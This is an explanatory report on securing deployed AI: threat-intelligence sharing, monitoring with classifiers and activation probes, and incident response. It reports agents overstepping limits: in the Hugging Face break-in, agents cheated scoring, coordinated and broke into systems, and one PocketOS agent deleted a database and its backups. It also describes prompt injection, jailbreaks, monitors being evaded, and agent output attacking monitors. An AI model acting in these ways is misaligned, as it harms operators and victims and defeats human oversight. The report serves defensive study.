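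The attribution in that case rests on one operator being a Russian speaker and on the group's methods and targets, which were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic also says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had tampered with hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in a report in July. That report supports the description of the method more than the role of AI, for which the evidence comes mainly from Anthropic.

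OpenAI's recent cases mostly involve propaganda. In August 2026 the company banned a group of Russian accounts that had promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described community of experts based in Israel (OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026)). OpenAI said the institute's website credited dozens of articles to the wrong authors.

Fortune (2026) was able to check some of this. It contacted a woman listed as an author, who hadn't known that the site was using her name. Other listed experts had died before the institute was founded. Archived copies showed that the site existed in February 2025 but published nothing until that October. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank. Fortune's checks are strong evidence that the site misused people's names, but the link to Russia depends on account data that only OpenAI holds.

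In October OpenAI announced that it had banned two more groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian group ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see it use the model to produce propaganda. An outside researcher could have studied the centre's publications without seeing those reports.

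Reports to a superior are revealing, but their writers have a reason to exaggerate. The operators wrote that news outlets had picked up their false stories. Outsiders can check that claim by looking for the stories, and they can also look for the nearly 100 articles the Iranian group placed under false names. They can't check who received the reports, and OpenAI doesn't know either.

OpenAI has been careful about linking one operation to another. In one case, an account had posted images that a known Chinese operation had also used, but OpenAI said this was not enough to establish a connection. Anyone can copy an image, so matching images are weak evidence unless account records also support the link.

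Google tracked many hacking groups for years before they used AI, so it can compare what someone does in Gemini with what it already knows about a group. It connected some of the activity with APT42, an Iranian group that used Gemini to research victims and write phishing emails tailored to their biographies. It left another group, UNC6148, unattributed. Registered users of Google's threat intelligence service can get the indicators, so many companies can search for these groups, but they have to trust Google's judgement about who was behind each Gemini account.

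The November 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who are moving from simple prompts to groups of agents that work with little supervision. In the previous edition, in September, Google warned that AI was giving attackers with few resources the reach of a state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). Anthropic has come to a similar view and concludes that a sophisticated attack is no longer good evidence of a sophisticated attacker. Analysts who used to take skilled work as a sign of a government will need other evidence, and the AI provider's account records may be the best available.

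### Where companies share what they know

Much sharing happens under private agreements like those Klein described. Sharing this way is quick when the people involved know each other, but it leaves out companies that nobody thought to invite. Several organisations are trying to include more of them.

MITRE started an AI incident-sharing scheme in 2024. A company submits an incident report, and MITRE removes identifying details before other members see it. The shared ATLAS vocabulary makes it easier to notice that two companies have suffered the same attack. The scheme is better suited to lessons that stay useful for months than to warnings needed the same day.

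The Frontier Model Forum is narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, lists what its members exchange:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and poisoned data
- threats of unauthorised access to models or tampering with them
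- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance with biological weapons

A propaganda operation run from a paying customer's account doesn't fit neatly into any of these. But one provider's warning about such an operation could help another, since a banned customer may well try a competitor next.

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed something broader, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, energy companies and other industries have run centres of this type for decades. Members send in reports, and the centre's analysts compare them and warn everyone else. By November 2026 the AI centre didn't seem to have opened. The government did launch Gold Eagle, but it exchanges information about software flaws rather than attackers.

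CISA would be a natural home for the centre because it belongs to the same department, but the White House has left the agency out of its AI task force (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). An August proposal would give CISA a clearer role by adding AI to the official list of critical sectors and making CISA the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). AI companies would then get access to a range of federal services and tools.

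The newest industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an NVIDIA-led alliance of more than 120 technology organisations announced in August 2026. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a draft under which companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. Reviewers would examine everything from the model to the people who supervised it, and no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE could then publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings. The alliance has invited outsiders to help write SAFE's rules.

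SAFE would also include agents that cause harm without an attacker, which conventional threat intelligence barely covers. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, expects near misses to be the most valuable part. If an agent tries to get around a restriction and fails, its operator has no reason to announce it, but another company that uses a similar agent would want to know.

### What holds sharing back

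Experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence second among AI security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Sharing faces four main obstacles, which existing schemes only partly address.

**Privacy.** A malware file usually contains little about its victims, but a conversation with an AI model may include names, medical details or stolen records. If the attacker used a stolen account, its records also include the owner's own conversations. The provider can remove personal details before sharing, but another company may need some of them, such as an attacker's alias, to recognise the same person. The provider can avoid much of this problem by sharing a description of the sequence of events, which other defenders can use without reading the conversation.

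Competition authorities worry when rivals exchange information that could help them coordinate prices or products. Sharing a description of a jailbreak is probably safe, but sharing news that a competitor's unreleased model has a dangerous new ability is riskier because it also reveals the competitor's plans. If every large provider refused the same customer after a warning from one of them, the customer might call it a boycott. The temporary US law that protects companies when they share vulnerability information also shields them from antitrust claims over sharing cyber threat indicators, but lawyers could disagree about whether an account of someone's conversation with a chatbot counts as one.

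**Liability.** A company that describes an attack on its assistant may be giving evidence to customers who want to sue. A provider may also name the wrong attacker, particularly if the real one used someone else's key. The NIST workshop slides warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, which would give companies a reason to stay silent. US aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. SAFE's draft promises confidentiality and an emphasis on learning over blame, but an industry group can't waive penalties or stop a lawsuit.

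Providers want to keep their methods for detecting misuse secret, because attackers would adapt to them. Governments hold classified information about who is seeking dangerous capabilities, and most staff at AI companies can't see it. A company may therefore be looking at an account that an intelligence agency would recognise, without either of them knowing.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) proposed a fusion centre to deal with this last problem. Fusion centre is the US government's term for a place where different organisations pool what they know about threats. Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, is more worried about biological threats than cyberattacks. Cyberattacks are common, and companies and officials already have channels for discussing them, at least for unclassified information.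 Biological misuse is rare, the relevant intelligence is highly sensitive, and no equivalent channel exists, so a model's developer may have little idea which requests should worry it.

Hersman's proposal followed a dispute that had damaged trust. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Access resumed at the end of the month after the two sides reached an agreement. Hersman argues that they had no shared facts and had to improvise the rules. A fusion centre could give them those facts earlier. But companies may hesitate to share evidence of misuse with a government that has just forced the withdrawal of models over a jailbreak.

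## Monitoring AI systems in operation

Conventional monitoring can miss a prompt injection. Suppose a customer asks a web shop's assistant about boots. The assistant retrieves a product review containing malicious instructions and follows them, emailing the customer's order history to a stranger. The security operations centre's records show the harness running normally, a service account with a valid key, a query to the order database and a message leaving through the mail server. All of these happen hundreds of times a day, so no rule raises an alert.

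To detect the attack, a monitor has to compare what the customer asked with what the assistant did. It needs the prompt (including the review), the model's output and the tool calls, which is why David C suggests logging all three. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may show why the model requested the email.

A jailbreak leaves even less for conventional tools to find. Someone who gets a chatbot to write malware uses the same kind of account and encrypted connection as someone who asks for a recipe, and only the text of their conversations differs.

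Text also takes more work to check than a sign-in, which has a handful of fields that a rule can test almost instantly. A prompt can be as long as several novels. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for Google DeepMind, and their longest prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

### From a log entry to a closed account

A large provider can't have people read every conversation, so it runs cheap checks on everything and expensive checks on a small share:

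1. The operator collects records from the model, the harness, the host (the computer that the harness runs on) and the network.
2. Fixed rules and small classifiers score every conversation.
3. A larger model reads the suspicious conversations in full.
4. People review the cases that still look suspicious.
5. The operator blocks the answer or action, limits the account or closes it.

The four layers in the first step, which the US agencies' October 2026 guidance also lists, show different parts of the web shop attack:

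| Layer | What it records | What it shows here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts, outputs, reasoning text | The instruction in the review and the request to send an email | Whether the harness sent the email |
| Harness | Users, retrieved passages, tool calls and results | An email that the customer didn't ask for | What a program does after a tool starts it |
| Host | Programs started, files opened | Nothing unusual | The reason for each event |
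| Network | Addresses contacted, amount of data sent | A message to an unfamiliar mail server | The contents of encrypted traffic |

The host and network records matter more when an agent runs code. If a coding agent asks to run a test, the harness may record only that request, while the network record shows that the test program contacted an unknown server. An analyst can connect the two records only if they share a session number or at least have accurate times.

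Rules work well for checking facts in these records. The shop could use them to flag any email to an address that isn't the customer's, or any account with five refused refunds. Judging the meaning of text requires a classifier, which may be a small separate model or a probe.

A probe uses numbers that the main model has already computed. As a model processes each token, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

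$$z_t = w \cdot x_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are learned from labelled conversations, and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the conversation is harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations. Because a single alarming word can raise the score, the researchers average it over neighbouring tokens.

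Only whoever runs the model can read its activations. The web shop rents its model from a provider, so it has to rely on rules, separate classifiers and whatever monitoring the provider does.

The response can depend on how sure the operator is and how much harm is possible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, a model with advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on the text and the model's activations, and looks for misuse afterwards. It gives accounts it considers higher risk a model that refuses more. Another monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for anything unauthorised. If this monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the task pauses and the user may be asked to review the action. If the task runs through another company's software, it stops.

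### Why most alerts are false

The rarity of attacks lowers the precision of AI monitoring, as it does for conventional alerts. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its first classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. A second, independent stage keeps 99% of the real alerts and 1% of the false ones.

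| | Malicious | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | – |
| After the first stage | 95 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| After the second stage | 94 | About 500 | 16% |

If $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are malicious, $r$ the share of those that a classifier catches and $f$ the share of harmless ones that it flags, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

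When only one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, the false-positive rate $f$ affects the first stage's precision far more than the detection rate $r$ does. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change that precision. For half of its alerts to be real, the first stage could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 105,000.

The second stage makes human review possible. At ten minutes each, reviewing every alert from the first stage would take more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. About 12 people could review the alerts that remain after the second stage. But the second stage can't catch the five attacks that the first one missed.

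The gain depends on the two stages making different mistakes. If both were trained on similar examples, the second might keep 20% of the false alerts instead of 1%. Reviewers would then get about 10,000 false alerts a day, and precision would be below 1%. Cunningham and colleagues found that the rankings of jailbreak attempts from a probe and a separate classifier were less similar than those from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though all of them had been trained on similar data.

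A precision of 16% is good enough to send a case to a reviewer but not to close accounts automatically, because the provider would shut out about five innocent customers for every attacker. Grouping alerts by account helps, since a persistent attacker tends to trigger several. A student on a security course may do the same, so someone still needs to read the conversations.

The provider also can't count the attacks it misses. If it checked 10,000 random conversations by hand, it would have about a 10% chance of finding any of the malicious ones. Providers therefore estimate the catch rate from attacks that testers write, but real attackers may behave differently.

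### What classifiers have achieved

Anthropic has published figures for several versions of its classifiers, which screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

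Cunningham and colleagues compared four later designs. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about such weapons.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts by testers | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
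| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The last design ran in shadow mode on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, which recorded what it would have refused without refusing anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, which the paper compares with 0.38% in the earlier 2025 paper. The new design accounts for little of this sevenfold drop, because the oldest design refused only 0.073% in the new paper's own table. The earlier figure is also for conversations, whereas the new one is for individual queries.

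The cost saving is clearer. The new design costs 3.5% as much to run as the oldest one. If the oldest design added roughly a quarter to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%.

There is weaker evidence that the last design is also harder to jailbreak. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious jailbreak. Because this rate rests on a single success, the true rate could plausibly be five times as high, which would make this design no better than the oldest one.

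None of these figures gives the classifiers' precision, because nobody knows how many of the refused queries were malicious. If nearly all were harmless, the false-positive rate would be about 0.05%, and the provider in the example would still get about 5,000 false alerts a day.

Requests about hacking are harder to monitor than requests about weapons of mass destruction, because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Someone who asks how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened may be planning to copy it or to prevent a similar one. Kramár and colleagues measured how often monitors for Gemini made mistakes on different kinds of request. In this table, the first two monitors are general-purpose models given written instructions, and the other two are probes. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses AI to improve programs, designed the last probe.

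| Monitor | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged | Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks over several messages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% |
| The team's selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |
| AlphaEvolve's probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 32.1% |

All four monitors flagged harmless security questions at least nine times as often as ordinary requests. A monitor that works well for a general chatbot could be very annoying at a company full of security engineers, so a single false-positive rate is of little use without a description of the users.

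The rates also depend on how the team weighted the two kinds of error. When it set each probe's threshold, it counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack. A company whose agent can move money might do the opposite and accept more interruptions.

Combining the two kinds of monitor worked better than using either alone. The probe classified the clear cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the uncertain ones. This produced fewer weighted errors than using Flash for everything, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since used the findings to put probes into Gemini. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't measure how well the probes perform on live traffic.

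### Delay, cost and coverage

A simple formula explains most of the savings in Anthropic's table. If every conversation goes through a first stage that costs $c_1$, and a share $e$ continues to a second stage that costs $c_2$, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the two-classifier design, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on all traffic costs 1, the design costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, and the small classifier accounts for about 77% of that. Replacing the small classifier with a probe, which costs almost nothing and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, cuts the total to about 0.055, an eighth as much. An operator who wants to save money should therefore start with the check that runs on all traffic, even though it is the cheaper one.

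Delay is harder to reduce, because a check can prevent harm only if it finishes before the answer or action does. If the second stage took two seconds and ran on 5.5% of requests, the average delay would be about a tenth of a second, but one request in 18 would wait two seconds. In a chat, the monitor can score the answer as the model writes it and cut it off partway through. With an agent, the harness can hold only the actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and emails to strangers, and the monitor can check the others afterwards.

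OpenAI at first checked its own coding agents' actions only after they had taken them. According to IT Brief Australia, the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported. That result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because employees report only what they notice. A faster system could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

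OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter monitoring for that model. Inside the company, the monitoring covers every session in which the model uses tools and alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI built a similar monitor for customers' sessions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no figure. The company also warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that seem unrelated to security.

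A smaller operator can save money by monitoring a random sample of conversations. Reading 10% of them misses 90% of one-off attacks, so sampling is a poor way to protect the engineering firm's bids. Sampling works better against persistent misuse. If someone has 20 malicious conversations, there is an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one.

### What practitioners still lack

In March 2026 NIST published a wider survey of monitoring, also known as NIST AI 800-4. To prepare it, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 people from NIST's AI consortium. The survey covers much more than security:

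| Category | A question for the web shop |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the assistant still quote the right return period after a model update? |
| Operations | Do answers arrive on time when the shop is busy? |
| Human factors | Do customers trust the assistant's advice too much? |
| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and policies? |
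| Large-scale impacts | Do some groups of customers get worse treatment? |

The number of categories is partly arbitrary. NIST's staff drafted their own list and also asked three LLMs for about six categories, then revised the result after the workshops. The categories still help a company notice work that nobody has taken on. If an assistant starts quoting the wrong return period, the cause could be a software fault or a poisoned help page, so the people who check quality and the people who check security need to see each other's alerts.

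The survey's main finding is that operators have few trusted standards. Participants said it was often unclear what to measure, how far a result could drift before someone should act, and what to do about an anomaly. Measures designed for one use often don't suit another, which makes it hard to build common tools.

Rao and colleagues also found practical obstacles to the pipeline described above. An assistant's records are often scattered across machines and suppliers, so sessions are hard to reconstruct. Human reviewers can't keep up when the number of users grows quickly. Qualified staff are hard to hire, and long agent tasks are expensive to monitor. Customers may not want to pay for monitoring, and companies have little reason to publish what it finds. Participants also said that many organisations don't check whether people break their terms of service, for example by adapting a model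 to produce child sexual abuse material.

The survey lists only one barrier specific to security, the difficulty of detecting an AI system that behaves differently when it is being watched. Other unsolved security problems also affect other kinds of monitoring, so Rao and colleagues put them in a general list. Security took up a larger share of the papers than of the workshop discussions, where people talked more about human factors.

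The survey records what practitioners find difficult but doesn't test solutions. Its evidence ends in June 2025, before most of the classifier results above. Those results make cost less of a concern, at least for large providers, but they don't establish what a smaller company should log or when it should act.

### Privacy

The engineering firm's logs contain the same secrets as the prompts, and removing names from the logs may not hide who wrote the prompts. Rao and colleagues cite a warning by Chan and others that the times and details of an agent's activities could identify its user.

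Anthropic's Clio tool avoids some of this by grouping conversations and showing staff general patterns. Its developers describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Grouping shows what thousands of people do, but it could easily hide 100 malicious conversations among 10 million, so a security team needs a way to retrieve individual conversations.

A firm can limit how often its staff read users' conversations. Software can score every conversation without a person reading any of them, and reviewers can open the text only after an alert, with a record of who opened it and why. The firm could also delete most full conversations after 30 days but keep a short record of each tool call for a year. If another company described a new attack six months later, the firm could still search for the same sequence of tool calls, though not for the attacker's wording in the deleted conversations.

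Some data never reaches the logs. One workshop participant pointed out that employers don't know which AI services staff use on their personal devices. If a company reads every prompt on its official assistant, some employees may move to a personal account that it can't monitor. Telling staff what the company records and who can see it helps prevent this.

### Systems that a provider can't watch

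Encryption can prevent a provider from monitoring its own service. With confidential computing, a customer can send prompts that the provider's staff can't read. A classifier could run inside the protected area of the processor that handles the prompts and release only a score or an alert. The customer would have to trust that the classifier reveals nothing else, and the provider's reviewers would have no text to check an alert against.

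A company that runs a model on its own machines has no provider watching for attacks, so it has to store the logs, run the classifiers and review the alerts itself. In return, it can run probes on the model's activations, and it doesn't have to send its prompts to another company. This arrangement suits a hospital with a capable security team better than a small shop.

A company that downloads a model can monitor its own use of it, but a criminal with the same weights can run the model without a monitor. One participant told NIST that open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer might learn about misuse from victims, or from companies that rent out computers to run the model, but it has no account to close. It therefore has to do most of its work before release, and everyone else has to watch their own systems for attacks.

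### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning text is useful because it can show a plan before the agent acts on it. If the web shop's assistant writes that it should follow the instruction in the review, the harness can stop the email before it goes out. Tool calls show only what the agent attempts, perhaps seconds before the damage occurs.

However, a model's written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions that included hints to particular answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. A suspicious plan in the reasoning is still a good reason for a monitor to raise an alert, but the absence of one doesn't prove that nothing is wrong.

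Developers have known since at least 2025 that this kind of monitoring might not last. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that year that called reasoning text a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to in tests.

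Customers often see less of the model's reasoning than the developer does, because some providers show them only a summary. That gives the web shop another reason to base its most important checks on the model's actions.

Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes text through some of its layers several times. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this didn't necessarily make Astra's own reasoning harder to read, but they feared that other companies would take the technique further until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Baker and others, quoted by Rao and colleagues, expect that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker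 model or higher running costs to keep reasoning readable, which they call a "monitorability tax".

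## Responding to AI incidents

When an alert turns out to be real, someone has to limit the damage, find the cause and decide when to switch the system back on. Many companies follow Special Publication 800-61, NIST's guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. The 2012 edition described a cycle in which a team prepares for incidents, detects and analyses them, contains them, removes the cause, restores the systems and then reviews what happened to prepare better for the next one.

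*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) revises the earlier edition because incidents have changed. In 2012 they were fairly rare and recovery usually took a day or two, so a separate team could handle each one from start to finish. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. The current edition spreads the work across the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework, with govern, identify and protect covering preparation, and detect, respond and recover covering the incident itself. Staff often need to share lessons as soon as they learn them, before recovery is finished.

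In all seven of the guide's example incidents, an attacker targets a computer system, for example by flooding a service with requests, stealing an administrator's password or installing ransomware. The formal definition of an incident is broader, covering threats to confidentiality, integrity or availability as well as violations of an organisation's security or acceptable use policies. An AI agent could violate those policies without an attacker.

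The guide lacks advice for that situation. Nelson and colleagues point out that an organisation has no direct control over its adversaries' methods. But an operator can pause its own agent, read its records and, if it owns the model, retrain it.

### Incidents that start with the AI system

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for such cases, aimed mainly at organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to National Law Review, the agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These safeguards can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to set the limits of the task or ensure human oversight. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one.

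The harm doesn't have to involve computers. The agencies' examples include moving machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outsiders and making payments.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This definition excludes prompt injection and models with a deliberate backdoor. In these cases the agencies treat the attacker as the main cause, and conventional methods already work well. Responders look for the hostile text, trace its source and warn other possible victims. A control incident has no attacker, and the cause may lie in how the developer trained the model or set up its task.

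RAND had used a related term, "loss of control", a year earlier. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The report was meant to help governments plan for emergencies. A control incident can be much smaller, such as one unauthorised payment, so a company may have to deal with several without any risk of catastrophe.

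### Three cases

Suppose the engineering firm has three AI incidents. On Monday, its AI purchasing agent is comparing steel prices online when it follows instructions hidden in a web page and sends the firm's order history to an outside address.

In one hypothetical incident, a maintenance agent is clearing space on a test server but lacks permission to delete some of the files. It searches the network, finds an administrator's password and uses it to erase the firm's backups. In another, an engineer asks an assistant for the safe load on a temporary beam, and the beam fails because the answer is too high.

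| Case | Cause | Control incident? | First steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile web page | An attacker's instruction | No, a cybersecurity incident | Cut off the agent's mail access; block the page |
| Erased backups | The agent's own choice of steps | Yes | Stop the agent; change the password; check similar agents |
| Wrong load | An error in the model's answer | No, a malfunction | Warn anyone who may have received a similar answer |

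The assistant's wrong answer caused the most physical damage, but the assistant did not bypass any controls. Tuesday's case would probably have been a near miss if the administrator's password had expired before the maintenance agent tried it.

Real cases can be harder to classify. In May 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. According to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*, the company's chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking. The deletion was uninstructed, but if the agent had permission to run the command, it broke only the unwritten policy against destroying customers' data. The case counts as a control incident only because the definition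 includes implicit policies.

A test by the security company Irregular is harder to classify. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that a fictional target's name happened to match a real domain, and an OpenAI model attacked the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. The action looks instructed because the model attacked the target it had been given, but nobody had intended it to touch a real company.

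Responders may also be unable to tell at first whether anyone instructed an agent. According to Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, argues that an agent's intent is usually unknown during an incident. Investigators have an identity, its permissions and a record of actions, so the article suggests that they start by asking whose credentials the agent used. That approach is sensible, though BeyondTrust would benefit from it. On both Monday and Tuesday, the firm should stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save its records. Classifying the incident matters later, when the firm decides whether to search for an attacker or change the agent.

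### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented control incident is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face's systems and OpenAI's own research systems, which made OpenAI a victim as well as the operator.

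The agents had instructions to hack, but only within the test. OpenAI calls their actions unintended and says the models were trying to solve the test problems. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that many agents believed their problems were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the automatic scoring. The research organisation METR, which investigated independently, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them eventually took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

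The break-in at Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on the 16th. Four days later, on the 20th, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. By comparison, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours.

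Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. By late May, an internal team had noticed that agents under test were reaching the internet. Early in July, agents caused an outage in an internal system, which OpenAI took offline and rebuilt, but by 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. Rebuilding a machine is a normal way to remove an intruder, but here the model caused the problem, and it was still running in other tests.

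Under the October definitions, the events in May would have been at least a near miss, and arguably a control incident, because the agents had already defeated a control. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Warning signs are easier to pick out after the event, and a laboratory that tests hacking agents probably sees a lot of odd behaviour. A rule to stop the test after any unexpected internet access would have removed the need to judge how serious the access was.

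OpenAI had already paused the agents involved when it announced in August that it had also suspended, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) used to prepare its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*.

### The ten practices

The agencies built on SP 800-61, so much of their advice would suit an ordinary break-in:

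| Phase | Familiar from conventional response | Specific to AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare (practices 1–2) | Drills, severity scores, outside auditors | Close off ways for an agent to copy its weights or run a model unmonitored |
| Detect (3–4) | Protected logs, decoys | Read the agent's reasoning; expect its output to attack the monitor |
| Respond (5–6) | Save evidence, revoke credentials, rebuild machines | Save weights and reasoning; pause similar agents; check findings with another family of models |
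| Recover (7) | Restore from verified copies, patch, test | Avoid training the model to repeat or hide the behaviour |
| Report (8–10) | Notify victims and authorities | Explain what the agent did without permission, and why; share near misses |

During preparation, senior leaders should also approve the risk before a training run, test or deployment begins. One assessment can cover several runs, so a laboratory doesn't need a meeting for each small experiment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should test their controls with both people and AI systems. They should use an AI tester only where it couldn't harm critical systems if it exceeded its task.

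For detection, the agencies recommend canaries, decoys such as a password file that no agent has a reason to open. Operators should also test their monitors, because many are language models that read an agent's output, and that output can work as a prompt injection against them. Shutdown policies should cover monitors that fail or show signs of tampering, since an agent could otherwise keep working unmonitored.

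**Saving the weights and test environment.** After an ordinary break-in, investigators copy the affected computer's disk. After an incident involving an AI agent, they also need the model's exact weights, because further training changes them and the version that caused the incident may soon be gone. The agencies recommend keeping the weights, the checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the test environment, as far as the investigation requires them. Investigators can then run the same model many times under the same conditions and measure how often the behaviour occurs.

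They should also keep reasoning records and tool calls that the system rejected. A blocked attempt to open a password file causes no damage, but it may show what the agent was trying to do an hour before it succeeded another way. They should read the reasoning records cautiously, since models often leave out what influenced them.

These records can contain customers' secrets, and a saved copy of the weights is another copy for someone to steal. MeriTalk reports that participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop recognised that saving records conflicts with privacy, but the practices don't remove that conflict. A company can at least decide before an incident who may order records to be saved and for how long.

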